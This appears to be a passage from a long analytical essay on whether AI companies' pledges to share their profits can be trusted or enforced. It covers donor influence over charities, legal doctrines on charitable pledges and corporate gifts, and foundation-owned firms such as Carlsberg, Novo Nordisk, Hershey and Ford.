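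In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve poor and minority families' access to credit. A year later both objected to a rule that would have favored mortgages with large down payments. The institute may well have objected without the donation, since such a rule would hurt the people it serves. A Coca-Cola donation looks worse. After the company's foundation gave $1 million to a children's dentistry association, the association stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and said the evidence was unclear.

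Some recipients resist when donors seek their political support. Electric utilities funded local chapters of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, and then asked for their support on energy rules. The NAACP's national office published a paper denouncing the practice. Chicago Booth describes ten case studies in which an environmental research group accused utilities of using philanthropy to manipulate politics and regulation.

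### The chief executive's favorite charity

Managers can benefit from a gift even if the company does not. *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy* (Masulis and Reza, 2014) studied the giving of Fortune 500 companies from 1997 to 2006. About two-thirds gave to charities with ties to their chief executive. On average, these gifts cost more than the executive's use of the corporate jet and other perks combined. Companies gave less when the chief executive owned more of the stock and so bore more of the cost.

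In 2003 Congress cut the top tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15%, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Private Benefits and Corporate Investment and Financing Decisions* explains. Executives who owned shares could then keep more of each dividend, so their companies' donations cost them more. Companies gave less, and for each $1 million they cut from donations, they paid at least $6.4 million more in dividends.

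Masulis and Reza also found that shareholders seem to dislike this kind of gift. When companies first disclosed charity awards connected to their officers and directors, their shares fell by 0.87% over three days. This drop does not prove that the gifts were selfish, because a generous gift also costs shareholders money. The ties between the charities and the executives are better evidence of that, as is the finding that companies tended to support causes their independent directors also cared about, and that chief executives at those companies received more pay than expected.

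Anthropic's founders avoid this problem when they give away their own shares. The company's match for employees' pledges uses value that belongs to all shareholders, but Anthropic disclosed the plan before outsiders could buy shares in its IPO.

### AI companies and the groups they fund

Technology companies funded a lot of academic AI research long before the recent pledges. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. A professor who hopes for another grant has a reason to be careful about criticizing the donor. This doesn't mean the companies dictated results, and some of this research needs computing power that universities cannot afford.

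The windfall clause has a connection of this kind, since O'Keefe and colleagues list OpenAI among their funders and the lead author gave an OpenAI email address. The clause could cost an AI company hundreds of billions of dollars, so this is hardly a clear case of capture. Still, a company may prefer a voluntary clause to a compulsory tax, and readers can take the connection into account only because their report discloses it.

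OpenAI's conduct in 2025 worried nonprofits more. In July it announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organizations. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August the company served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, one for him and one for Encode, the small AI policy group where he is general counsel. Encode had criticized OpenAI's plan to restructure and supported SB 53, a California bill that required large AI companies to be more open about safety. In an account reprinted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says a sheriff's deputy arrived at dinnertime with a demand for, among other things, his private messages about the bill.

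Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoenas were part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk, whose side Encode had taken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon said that using a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had only commented on SB 53, not opposed it. The Midas Project, another critic, received a nearly identical subpoena seeking its communications with journalists. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that an OpenAI lawyer told the San Francisco Standard the subpoenas were meant to expose conflicts of interest.

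OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk was funding its critics, particularly as Encode had involved itself in the case, but it is less clear why it needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. Whatever its intention, a small nonprofit considering criticism of OpenAI in late 2025 had reason to fear that it might miss out on a grant or face a legal bill. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas and the foundation's close ties to the company among the reasons for nonprofit leaders' unease. None of this shows that a grant has changed what any recipient said.

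AI companies and their leaders also spend directly on politics. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta has funded political groups of its own, and Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action supports the other side. Most of this spending is easier for voters to recognize as political than a grant to a respected charity, which looks like kindness.

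### Does a pledge replace a tax?

A company that promises to share its gains can tell lawmakers that taxing those gains is unnecessary. The promise is less valuable to the public than a tax, because the company chooses the terms and can often change them.

O'Keefe and colleagues present the windfall clause as an addition to taxes. They call themselves "thoroughly supportive of public solutions" and say companies could adopt the clause before governments act. They also argue that it can help people a tax would not. A government mainly spends tax revenue on its own citizens, but people could lose their jobs to AI in countries that have no AI companies to tax. Poorer countries could be badly hurt if automation makes their cheap labor less useful to manufacturers, and a windfall fund could spend money there.

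That is the best argument for a voluntary clause, at least until countries agree on a way to share tax revenue. O'Keefe and colleagues are less persuasive when they say that taxes do less good per dollar than the best philanthropies. It would be fairer to compare taxes with the average corporate gift, since much corporate giving goes to causes near the company's offices or, as Masulis and Reza found, to causes its chief executive cares about.

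One objection to the clause is what psychologists call moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to behave badly afterward. Executives whose company had signed a windfall clause might feel entitled to fight a tax harder or take less care over safety. O'Keefe and colleagues support public solutions, which answers the suspicion that they want the clause to replace taxes, but their support does not bind the companies that sign. A clause could deal with part of the problem by forbidding signatories to cite it when they lobby against a tax.

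Gifts also reduce tax revenue directly. Suppose an American company with $100 billion in taxable income gives $5 billion to charity. It can now deduct the part above 1% of its income, or $4 billion, which saves it $840 million at the federal rate of 21%. Taxpayers therefore bear about a sixth of the cost of a gift whose purpose the company chose.

The historical evidence on displacement is mixed. Walsh's side claimed that private fundraising for Belgium almost stopped during the First World War after the Rockefeller Foundation announced that it would send relief, which suggests that a large promise can make others feel excused from giving. But Clotfelter's figures show that corporate taxes and giving can rise together.

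By 2026 politicians were proposing to take much more than companies had offered. Axios reported that on the day Anthropic filed its confidential plans for an IPO, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a national wealth fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wanted a tax on data centers. At Anthropic's IPO price, half the company would be worth about $750 billion, roughly four times its own fund and its founders' pledge combined. (The price would presumably fall if Congress passed such a law.)

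OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund in 2026, which would give citizens a stake in the growth that AI brings. This is some evidence that AI companies are willing to share some of the gains with the public. But OpenAI left open how governments and companies would pay for the fund, so the cost to OpenAI could range from trivial to enormous. Sanders's plan specifies who pays, but its fund would be American, so people in other countries would have no obvious claim on it.

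### Self-interest and lasting pledges

Self-interest can make a pledge last longer, because a business reason for giving can pass to the next chief executive when a generous founder retires. At Dayton Hudson, for example, managers from outside the Dayton family had a practical reason to keep the 5% rule once Minnesota's legislature helped the company fight off a takeover.

Companies that give to get something in return have less reason to continue once they no longer need it. AI companies currently want good relations with regulators, new shareholders and scarce researchers, but each of those needs could fade. Fear of a tax is an especially unreliable motive, because it weakens both if the threat passes and if the tax is enacted. The Rockefellers' concessions to Congress lasted only as long as they needed a charter from it. Governments and employees are therefore in the best position to ask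 for binding terms now, while the companies still need something from them.

Binding terms would not by themselves prevent capture, since a company can pay in full and on time and still expect recipients to be grateful. Long grants with no conditions would help, because a nonprofit that already has five years' funding can criticize the donor in the second year without losing the money. Bertrand and colleagues' results also support requiring any group that comments on an AI regulation to name the AI companies that fund it.

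## When can anyone force a company to keep a promise to give?

If a company has only announced a gift, usually nobody can force it to give. American courts enforce a promise to give mainly when the charity has given something in return or has relied on the promise. A company can bind itself more firmly by signing a contract, writing the promise into its charter or handing over assets, but even then the people who would eventually benefit can rarely sue.

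The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest. Details vary by state.

| Legal form | Who can sue | What they must prove | How the promise can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Almost nobody | A real promise to them, and usually reliance on it | The company announces a new plan |
| Signed pledge | The charity it names | A promise, plus something given in return or reliance | The donor can withdraw until the charity has given something or relied |
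| Contract | The other party, and sometimes a named beneficiary | A valid agreement and a breach | The parties agree to amend it |
| Charter provision | Shareholders | That the company or its directors broke the charter | The board proposes an amendment and shareholders approve it |
| Charitable trust | The attorney general, a trustee and occasionally others | That the trust covers the assets and the trustee misused them | A court approves the change |
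| Completed transfer of shares | The new owner | That the donor meant to give the shares and delivered them | The donor cannot take them back |

### Announcements

For about twenty years Armand Hammer, who ran the oil company Occidental Petroleum, said publicly and privately that he would leave his art collection, worth $300 million to $400 million, to the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The museum named a wing after Hammer and his wife, and Occidental paid $2 million to expand and refurbish it. In January 1988, after the two sides failed to agree on terms, Hammer decided to build his own museum. The county museum had no contract to enforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (Holland, 1991).

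A charity in that position has to show that the donor made a promise rather than merely described a plan. Two Iowa cases from 1974, both about a failed attempt to found a college in Charles City, show how much the wording matters. According to Quimbee's *Pappas v. Bever*, a donor signed a form saying that he "intend[ed]" to give $5,000, and he had paid $2,000 when the college closed. The court held that he owed nothing more. In *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Co* (1974), a telephone company had sent the fundraiser a letter confirming that a manager had approved its $15,000 contribution, and the Iowa Supreme Court made the company pay.

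An AI company's announcement may fail even earlier. If the company promises money to public causes but has not yet chosen them, no charity can claim that the company promised it anything.

### Signed pledges

Under the common law, the judge-made law that governs most American contracts, even a signed promise binds only if the other side gives or promises something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. The rule separates bargains from generous impulses, and an exchange is some evidence that the promisor was serious. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, a charity can enforce a pledge only if it gave consideration or was harmed by relying on the pledge, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2015).

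Judges have sometimes worked hard to find consideration. In 1921 Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College in Pennsylvania $5,000, payable thirty days after her death, for a memorial fund in her name to educate students for the ministry. She paid $1,000 in 1923 and withdrew the promise in 1924, and after she died the college sued her estate for the rest. Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, ruled for the college in *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown* (1927). He reasoned that by accepting the $1,000 the college had taken on an implied duty to publicize her name along with the scholarship, and that this duty was enough to make the gift a bargain.

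Judge Kellogg dissented. Johnston had called her promise a gift, and he saw no reason for the court to "strain" to make it a trade. He also thought that any offer she had made required the college to act, not just to promise, and that the offer ended when she died before the college had acted. Kellogg's reading of her words is more natural. But under Cardozo's approach, a company that pays the first installment of a pledge and requires the charity to name a program after it may have made a contract.

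Without a bargain, a charity can still recover in some cases if it relied on the promise. Suppose a company promises a hospital $10 million for a clinic, and the hospital signs a building contract because of it. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, a court can hold the company to its word. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law that courts are free to reject, sets out the general test in section 90(1):

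- the promisor should reasonably have expected the other side, or a third person, to rely on the promise;
- one of them did rely on it;
- only enforcement can avoid injustice.

Section 90(2) relaxes this test for a charitable subscription, which is a promise to give money or property to charity. Such a promise binds "without proof that the promise induced action or forbearance," according to the text reproduced in H2O's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance*.

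Most courts have not gone that far. Abely (2022), in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*, found that only Iowa and New Jersey had adopted the rule without qualification. One reason may be that, under the section's official comments, reliance is still relevant to whether breaking the promise would be unjust. In 1989 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce an oral promise of $25,000 to a synagogue, even though the synagogue had put the money in its budget. The judges thought the budget entry reflected the synagogue's hope of receiving the money rather than reliance on the promise. In Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI and Anthropic, a donor can revoke a bare promise until the charity has relied on it so heavily that the charity cannot back out without substantial injury.

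Bashas', an Arizona supermarket chain, promised $250,000 over ten years to help expand a medical campus. It had paid $40,000 when it filed for bankruptcy. A federal court declined to enforce the rest because the charity had signed no binding contracts in reliance on the pledge and its survival was not in danger, and because there was no evidence that other donors had given because of Bashas'.

Abely argues that courts should enforce charitable promises without requiring reliance or injustice, because private giving serves the public. She quotes another scholar, Mary Becker, who considered the reliance test circular because charities that learn the legal rule will rely on formal pledges only where courts enforce them. Kentucky's highest court gave a good reason for caution in 1943, when it doubted that a charity that had lost nothing by trusting a donor should share in an insolvent estate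 alongside the creditors. Some donors might also promise less if they could not change their minds. These objections carry less weight when the donor is a solvent AI company with plenty of lawyers, but the law in most states does not make that distinction.

Charities may also choose not to sue. In August 2016 Duke University claimed the unpaid part of an $18.75 million pledge from the estate of the energy executive Aubrey McClendon, then withdrew the claim within days. A charity that takes a donor's family to court may frighten off other donors. Standard pledge forms usually do not specify whether the pledge is enforceable, according to *Charitable Pledges*, a law review article. A donor and a charity could settle that question by adding one sentence to the form.

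### Contracts

A full contract avoids the consideration problem because each side takes on a duty. Ben & Jerry's independent board could sue Unilever because the merger agreement gave it that right. The agreement could have been much weaker if Unilever had controlled the board from the start, since the parties to a contract can usually amend it or decline to enforce it.

That is a risk for a windfall clause. In O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, the AI company contracts with "distributors", which would receive the money and spend it or pass it on. If the company appointed a distributor's directors, it would in effect be negotiating with itself whenever it wanted easier terms. An independent charity would be a better distributor, preferably alongside a second charity with its own right to sue.

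Members of the public generally could not enforce the contract, even if they stood to gain from it. Courts let an outsider sue only when the parties meant to give that outsider a right, and a promise to benefit humanity does not identify anyone in particular.

### May directors give shareholders' money away?

Unlike a founder giving away her own shares, directors who make a corporate gift are giving away money that would otherwise belong to the business and its shareholders. A shareholder might therefore challenge the gift, and the company could use the challenge as a reason not to pay.

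The strictest case is *Dodge v. Ford*. Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends in 1916, although his company had plenty of cash, and said he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million, reasoning that a business exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders." But it let Ford carry out his expansion plans, and it distinguished modest humanitarian spending, such as a hospital for employees, from a general plan to benefit mankind at shareholders' expense. Ford probably hurt his case by stating his aims so openly.

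State legislatures later passed laws that expressly allowed corporate giving. In *A.P. Smith v. Barlow* (1953), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a valve manufacturer's gift of $1,500 to Princeton University. The judges accepted that companies benefit from educated workers and a healthy society, and noted that the directors had not favored a pet charity. H2O's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* explains that this reasoning gives boards wide freedom. Directors must pursue long-term value for shareholders, but they decide how long the term is, and almost any donation might pay off eventually.

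A corporate gift can still be unlawful if it is too large. Quimbee's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* describes a controlling shareholder, Girard Henderson, who asked his company's board to give stock worth $528,000 to a foundation for a boys' camp. His former wife's holding company sued. In 1969 a Delaware judge considered whether the gift was reasonable, using the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving as a guide, and upheld it. The gift was about 2.8% of the company's $19.1 million income, well below the 5% limit then in force.

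Delaware's courts allowed more in *Kahn v. Sullivan*, which arose from Hammer's change of mind. Occidental agreed to spend about $50 million on a building for his new museum and a garage for its own use, and about $39 million more to fund the museum's operations. Together, these were about 15% of its 1988 pre-tax earnings. Shareholders sued, and some of them settled. Justice Holland upheld the settlement and agreed with the lower court that the gift was probably within the range of reasonableness. The case is weaker support for large gifts than it seems, because neither court held a full trial. The lower court had approved the settlement with some distaste and called its benefits to shareholders "meager."

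On these tests, directors could almost certainly approve any pledge an AI company has made so far. A windfall clause is less certain to pass. O'Keefe and colleagues cite *Theodora* and *Kahn* to argue that the clause is defensible because its expected cost at signing is low. If a court instead judged the payment when it fell due, it would be assessing 9.8% of the company's profit in their example, just under today's 10% limit on deductions. The share would pass 10% once profit exceeded about $5.1 trillion.

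Directors can still lose in court if they refuse to connect generosity with the business. Craigslist, the classified ads site, charged for very few of its listings. Its two controlling shareholders adopted a "poison pill", which makes it costly to buy a large stake, partly to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from changing the site's culture after they died. A Delaware court struck it down in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Chancellor William Chandler admired their wish to serve communities, but thought an ordinary company was not a suitable vehicle for "purely philanthropic ends" when other shareholders wanted a return. He also wrote that courts would not normally question a rational judgment that charitable giving helps shareholders. The two shareholders lost in part because they made no serious attempt to show that link.

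All these cases concern whether directors may give. None of them obliges a board to give anything.

### What a public benefit corporation adds

The public benefit corporation, which Delaware created in 2013, largely removes the difficulty Craigslist's founders faced. Its directors must balance profit against other interests, so they can defend a large gift without showing that it will raise profits.

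The duty is hard to enforce in the other direction. A director meets it by making an informed, disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's price two trading days after its IPO, $2 million was about 22,800 shares, so a small investment fund could qualify. Under the law, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the company's purpose.

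Suppose Halden, the fictional company from earlier, became a public benefit corporation, named retraining displaced workers as its purpose in its charter, and then stopped all its donations. A displaced worker could not sue. A shareholder could, but would have to show that the board was uninformed, had a conflict of interest or made a choice no sensible person would approve. The shareholder would also have little financial reason to sue, since they would be paying lawyers to make the company spend more of its profit on other people.

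A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

Amendments in 2020 also made it easier for a company to drop the status. Dropping it used to require approval from two-thirds of the voting shares. Now a simple majority can approve the change after the board proposes it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

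A charter could require the company to pay 5% of its profit to an independent charity each year, which would make a breach much easier to prove than if the charter only named a purpose. It could also give that charity a special share with a veto over any amendment to the clause. Without that veto, the shareholders who would gain from repealing the promise could vote to repeal it.

### Charitable trusts and the attorney general

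Once a company puts assets in a charitable trust, it can no longer use them for itself. It can create the trust by transferring the assets to a trustee, or by declaring that it now holds them as trustee for a charitable purpose. The trustee must then use them for that purpose, even if the company no longer wants to give them away.

Not every gift to a charity creates such a strict duty. *Denckla v. Independence Foundation*, a Delaware case, distinguishes restricted gifts from absolute gifts, which a charitable corporation may use for any of its purposes. If a company gives shares to a foundation "for its general purposes," the foundation's directors are therefore free to change programs. They have much less freedom to do so if the company gives the shares to retrain displaced workers.

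Changing a restricted purpose usually requires court approval. Under the doctrine of *cy pres*, judges can redirect a trust when its purpose has become impossible or has lost its relevance. Brody (2004) describes the traditional aim as finding what the donor would have wanted if they had foreseen the new circumstances. Trustees may also ask a court for approval before they spend. In *In re Estate of Du Pont* (Allen, 1994), a Delaware medical center that held money under a will asked the court to approve its spending plan, and the state sent a deputy attorney general.

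Courts can hold a charitable gift to its stated purpose even when its value grows enormously. Beryl Buck left oil stock worth roughly $10 million for charitable purposes in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. Its value rose to more than $250 million after Shell bought the oil company in 1979. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but in 1986 a California court refused. The money could probably have done more good elsewhere, but the same strictness would stop a trustee from arguing that an AI company's shares had become too valuable to spend on the promised cause.

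State attorneys general enforce charitable trusts because the beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to do it themselves. They also supervise nonprofit corporations, and can demand records, sue trustees who misuse assets, and ask a court to recover money or replace the people in charge. They can also oppose a transaction until the charity accepts conditions, as California's attorney general did with OpenAI in 2025.

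Members of the public rarely have standing, the right to bring a case, because misuse of a charitable fund harms none of them in particular. Donors have more reason to care, but in the traditional view they gave up their interest in the money when they donated it. Courts also worry that charities would spend their funds defending lawsuits from dissatisfied donors and strangers. Trustees, directors and people with a special interest in the charity can have standing, as can donors in some states who created a trust or kept a right to enforce the terms of their gift. California's attorney general can also authorize a private person to bring a case. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, over money he had given it, raised the question of standing.

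Enforcement therefore depends heavily on one elected or appointed official, who has limited staff and may prefer a settlement. The official can also act only if there are charitable assets to protect. Anthropic's fund for public causes is a company that Anthropic owns, so the shares in it probably fall outside the official's supervision unless Anthropic has put them in trust.

### Shares that have changed hands

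Once a donor has delivered shares and the recipient has accepted them, the gift is complete. The recipient no longer needs to prove consideration or reliance, because it already owns the shares. A later board cannot reverse the gift, except in unusual cases such as a transfer that cheated creditors.

A completed transfer best protects the amount of a pledge but does little to protect its purpose. A donor that appoints the recipient's directors can still influence when they sell the donated shares and whom they support. The strongest arrangement combines a completed transfer with a restricted charitable purpose and trustees the company cannot remove.

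### When a company advertises its promise

A company that uses a pledge to attract customers or investors also faces laws against misleading them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. If an AI company advertised that it would donate $1 from every subscription and never did, the FTC would have a fairly easy case. A general promise to share the benefits of AI would be much harder to enforce, because breaking a promise after a change of mind is not in itself deceptive.

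Private suits are more difficult. In 1998 an activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the state's false advertising laws could apply to such statements, and Nike settled the next year, agreeing to pay $1.5 million to a labor monitoring group. Kasky had not claimed any loss of his own, but in 2004 California's voters changed the law so that private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under those laws.

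Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares. To win a fraud suit under the main federal rule, an investor must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that relying on it caused a loss. Buyers in an IPO generally do not have to prove intent if the registration statement contained a serious falsehood. But courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague aspirations, and a company that describes its pledge as voluntary and revocable has warned investors that it may not pay.

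The harder problem for shareholders who sue is showing a loss, because they are usually richer when a company keeps money it had promised to charity. They might lose money if the broken pledge caused a scandal or drove away staff, but any damages would go to them, not to the charities.

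## Which ways of sharing profits have lasted for decades?

A completed transfer of shares is the hardest gift to reverse, and some Danish companies have belonged to foundations for generations. Carlsberg's beer profits have funded science since the nineteenth century without depending on the generosity of a company board. Legal limits on profit can also last, but when New York let landlords leave a limited-profit housing scheme after 20 years, they withdrew tens of thousands of apartments. Two newer schemes, for flu viruses and genetic data, suggest that companies pay much more readily when they need something in return.

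### Carlsberg and the Novo Nordisk Foundation

An industrial foundation owns a controlling stake in a business and usually gives away part of the dividends it receives. J.C. Jacobsen, who started the Carlsberg brewery in 1847, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to run a laboratory. The foundation became the brewery's sole owner when he died in 1887. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the foundation's board from its own members, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S* (2024). The brewery therefore does not choose the people who decide on the grants.

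The amount given still depends on a yearly decision, but the foundation's board makes it, not the company, based on the results the board expects. Carlsberg's *Annual General Meeting* (2026) records that shareholders approved a dividend of 29 kroner a share in March 2026. That would bring the foundation a little over 1.1 billion kroner. The Carlsberg Foundation (2026) reports that it awarded 757 million kroner (about $115 million) to basic research in 2025 and budgeted 900 million for 2026.

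Jacobsen's arrangement has loosened over time. After Carlsberg merged with its rival Tuborg in 1970, the charter required the foundation to own at least 51% of the shares. Since 2013 it has required only 51% of the votes, so that Carlsberg can raise money by selling new shares without the foundation having to buy half of them. The foundation now owns just under 30% of the company. The foundation could not have made these changes alone, because the Academy and the Danish Business Authority, a government agency, must also approve any change to the charter (Carlsberg Foundation's *Our purposes*).

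The Novo Nordisk Foundation works on a larger scale. Through an investment company, Novo Holdings, it controls Novo Nordisk, a drug maker, and Novonesis, which makes enzymes and microbes for industry. The foundation's articles require it to keep a majority of the votes in both. It does this with A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as the ordinary B shares, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership* explains. The foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. For every 100 shares in the company, it holds roughly 24 A shares and four of the 76 B shares, which together carry 244 of the 316 votes.

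The extra votes bring control but no extra money. About 28% of Novo Nordisk's dividends go to Novo Holdings and the rest to other investors. Novo Holdings adds the returns on its other investments and pays a dividend to the foundation, whose board chooses the grants. In 2025 Novo Holdings received about 15 billion kroner from the two companies and earned 5.8 billion from its other investments (Novo Holdings (2026)). According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, the foundation awarded a record 11.8 billion kroner (about $1.8 billion) that year, including some philanthropic investments. The foundation must also keep back a reasonable amount, partly so that it can buy shares if its companies need capital.

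That record came in a bad year for Novo Nordisk. Its falling share price helped cut the assets of Novo Holdings by 34%, from €142 billion to €93 billion, BioSpace reported. Grants probably held up because the foundation had saved money in better years, and because about half of Novo Holdings' results over the past decade came from investments outside the group. Rosenwald's fund had neither when Sears shares collapsed. But grants can lag behind profits, so they could still fall if Novo Nordisk has a long slump.

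### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

In Denmark, industrial foundations own enough companies for researchers to compare them with other companies. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues followed 394 of these companies from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies.

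Much of that gap may come from which companies were compared. A founder typically hands over a business that is already about 30 years old, so the foundation-owned group leaves out companies that failed young. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at companies that had reached 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison is better evidence, but founders may still choose a foundation for companies that were already sturdier. The foundation-owned companies were also far larger, averaging 817 employees against 38.

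The study counted a company as gone if it went bankrupt or another company absorbed it. A foundation that must keep its majority can refuse any buyer, so some of the difference in survival follows from the charter. Family-owned companies can also refuse buyers, and Thomsen and colleagues found no significant difference between them and foundation-owned companies in how often they closed or merged.

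Economic theory gives reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, since nobody on a foundation's board gets rich when profits rise and no outsider can buy the company to replace poor managers, but the results are mixed. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018), a review of the research, describes a study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, which found lower returns on assets and slower sales growth overall. However, large foundation-owned companies earned more than other large companies, while small ones earned less than other small ones. Another study found the same split between listed and unlisted companies. Thomsen concludes that the model is financially viable, which seems fair.

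None of this measures how much the foundations gave. Thomsen and colleagues excluded foundations that put charity ahead of the business, and the charters of those they kept typically made owning the company the most important aim. A Danish foundation could therefore satisfy its charter by cutting its grants to protect the company through a bad decade. Those priorities make sense if the company is the only source of future grants, but a pledge to share the gains from AI would need to put giving ahead of protecting the company.

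### Novo's new board

In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed how much power its votes gave it over Novo Nordisk. The company had been losing market share to Eli Lilly in American weight-loss drugs, and its shares had lost about two-thirds of their value since 2024. The company's board offered to add a few members, but the foundation wanted a more thorough change, according to its statement (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025), and proposed that its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also chair the company's board.

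The company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors left at a shareholders' meeting on November 14, less than four weeks after the dispute became public. Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) reported that no one had chaired both the company and the foundation before. The foundation had enough votes to win without any other shareholder. Reuters (2025) reported that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the company's third-largest shareholder, announced beforehand that it would abstain.

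The foundation had promised on its website to keep an "arm's length relationship" and to support company chairs independent of it. This was only a policy, and the foundation set it aside when it lost confidence in the board. Sørensen plans to stay for two or three years and find a successor. Some investors welcomed the change, since the old board had made expensive mistakes. But Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen quote an analyst who thought the foundation's 77% of the votes gave it "carte blanche".

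The episode is mostly encouraging for anyone hoping to rely on a foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could replace the people running its company, whereas Ben & Jerry's independent board could only sue its owner. But a foundation chair who also leads the company may find it harder to judge the company's conduct, or to sell some of its shares, on behalf of the charity.

The Carlsberg Foundation, by contrast, has reduced its automatic seats on the brewery's board. All five members of the foundation's board used to get one, but since 2023 only two have. The foundation's chair, Majken Schultz, told the Danish newspaper Børsen that she would never do what Sørensen did (Kongskov 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*).

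### The Hershey Trust

Some American companies also belong to charities. Thomsen and Kavadis's *Enterprise Foundations* lists the chocolate maker Hershey alongside Carlsberg, Ikea and Rolex. Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, who had no children, founded a school for orphan boys in Pennsylvania in 1909. In 1918 he gave its trust his shares in the chocolate company, then worth about $60 million. The school now has an endowment of well over $10 billion and educates about 2,000 children from poor families for free.

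By 2002 the trust had more than half its money in Hershey shares, which gave it about 31% of the company and 77% of the votes. The trustees decided to sell to spread the risk, and the chewing gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the whole business. Employees and town residents protested, fearing that a buyer would close the factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, persuaded a local court to block a sale temporarily. In September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale.

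Fisher's job was to protect the trust's charitable purpose, which was to educate children, not to preserve jobs in the town. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated from how the share price moved that stopping the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. A one-off share price reaction is a rough measure, and Hershey's shares have risen a great deal since. But the case shows that an elected enforcer may put voters ahead of a trust's beneficiaries. Pennsylvania's legislature then made it harder for the trust to sell control.

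Critics later objected to the trustees' high pay and to the trust's purchase in 2006, for about $12 million, of a struggling golf course whose investors included local business leaders. Agreements with the attorney general's office in 2013 and 2016 tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and limited trustees' pay and terms of office. The school still gets the money after more than a century, so Milton Hershey's promise has held in the way that matters most. But the trustees have had little reason to be careful with the money, because the income is enormous and the children cannot vote them out.

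### Ford and the American limit

Edsel Ford, Henry Ford's son, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. After Edsel and Henry died in the 1940s, the foundation received nearly 90% of the Ford Motor Company's shares, all of them non-voting. The family kept all the voting shares and avoided an estate tax that might have forced it to sell the company.

The family kept control of the company but gradually lost control of the foundation, whose trustees hired professional staff and supported causes that many of the Fords disliked. The foundation began selling its Ford shares in 1956, in what was then the largest public offering ever, and had sold them all by 1974. Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, resigned from the foundation's board two years later, complaining that its staff showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had funded it.

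From the family's point of view, this was a failure. The public did rather well from it, because the money stayed in charity and no longer depended on one car company. But by selling, the foundation also gave up its claim on Ford's later profits. A foundation that wants to share the gains from a growing business has to keep its stake and accept some risk.

In 1969, Congress made structures like Ford's illegal for most American foundations. Lawmakers suspected that rich families were using foundations to avoid tax while keeping their companies, and that companies under family control paid charities very small dividends. A private foundation, together with its main donors and their families, can now generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting shares. If a founder has 15% of the votes, the foundation can have only 5%. The foundation can't get around the limit by holding nonvoting shares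 if the family has more than 20% of the votes. A foundation that receives too many shares usually has five years to sell the excess. After that, it owes a tax of 10% of the excess shares' value, rising to 200% if it still does not sell them.

Schools and public charities are exempt from the rule, which is why the Hershey Trust could keep its shares. Thomsen and colleagues think the rule blocks a useful form of ownership. Congress meant it to stop a real abuse, but Denmark's supervision of foundations deals with that abuse more directly.

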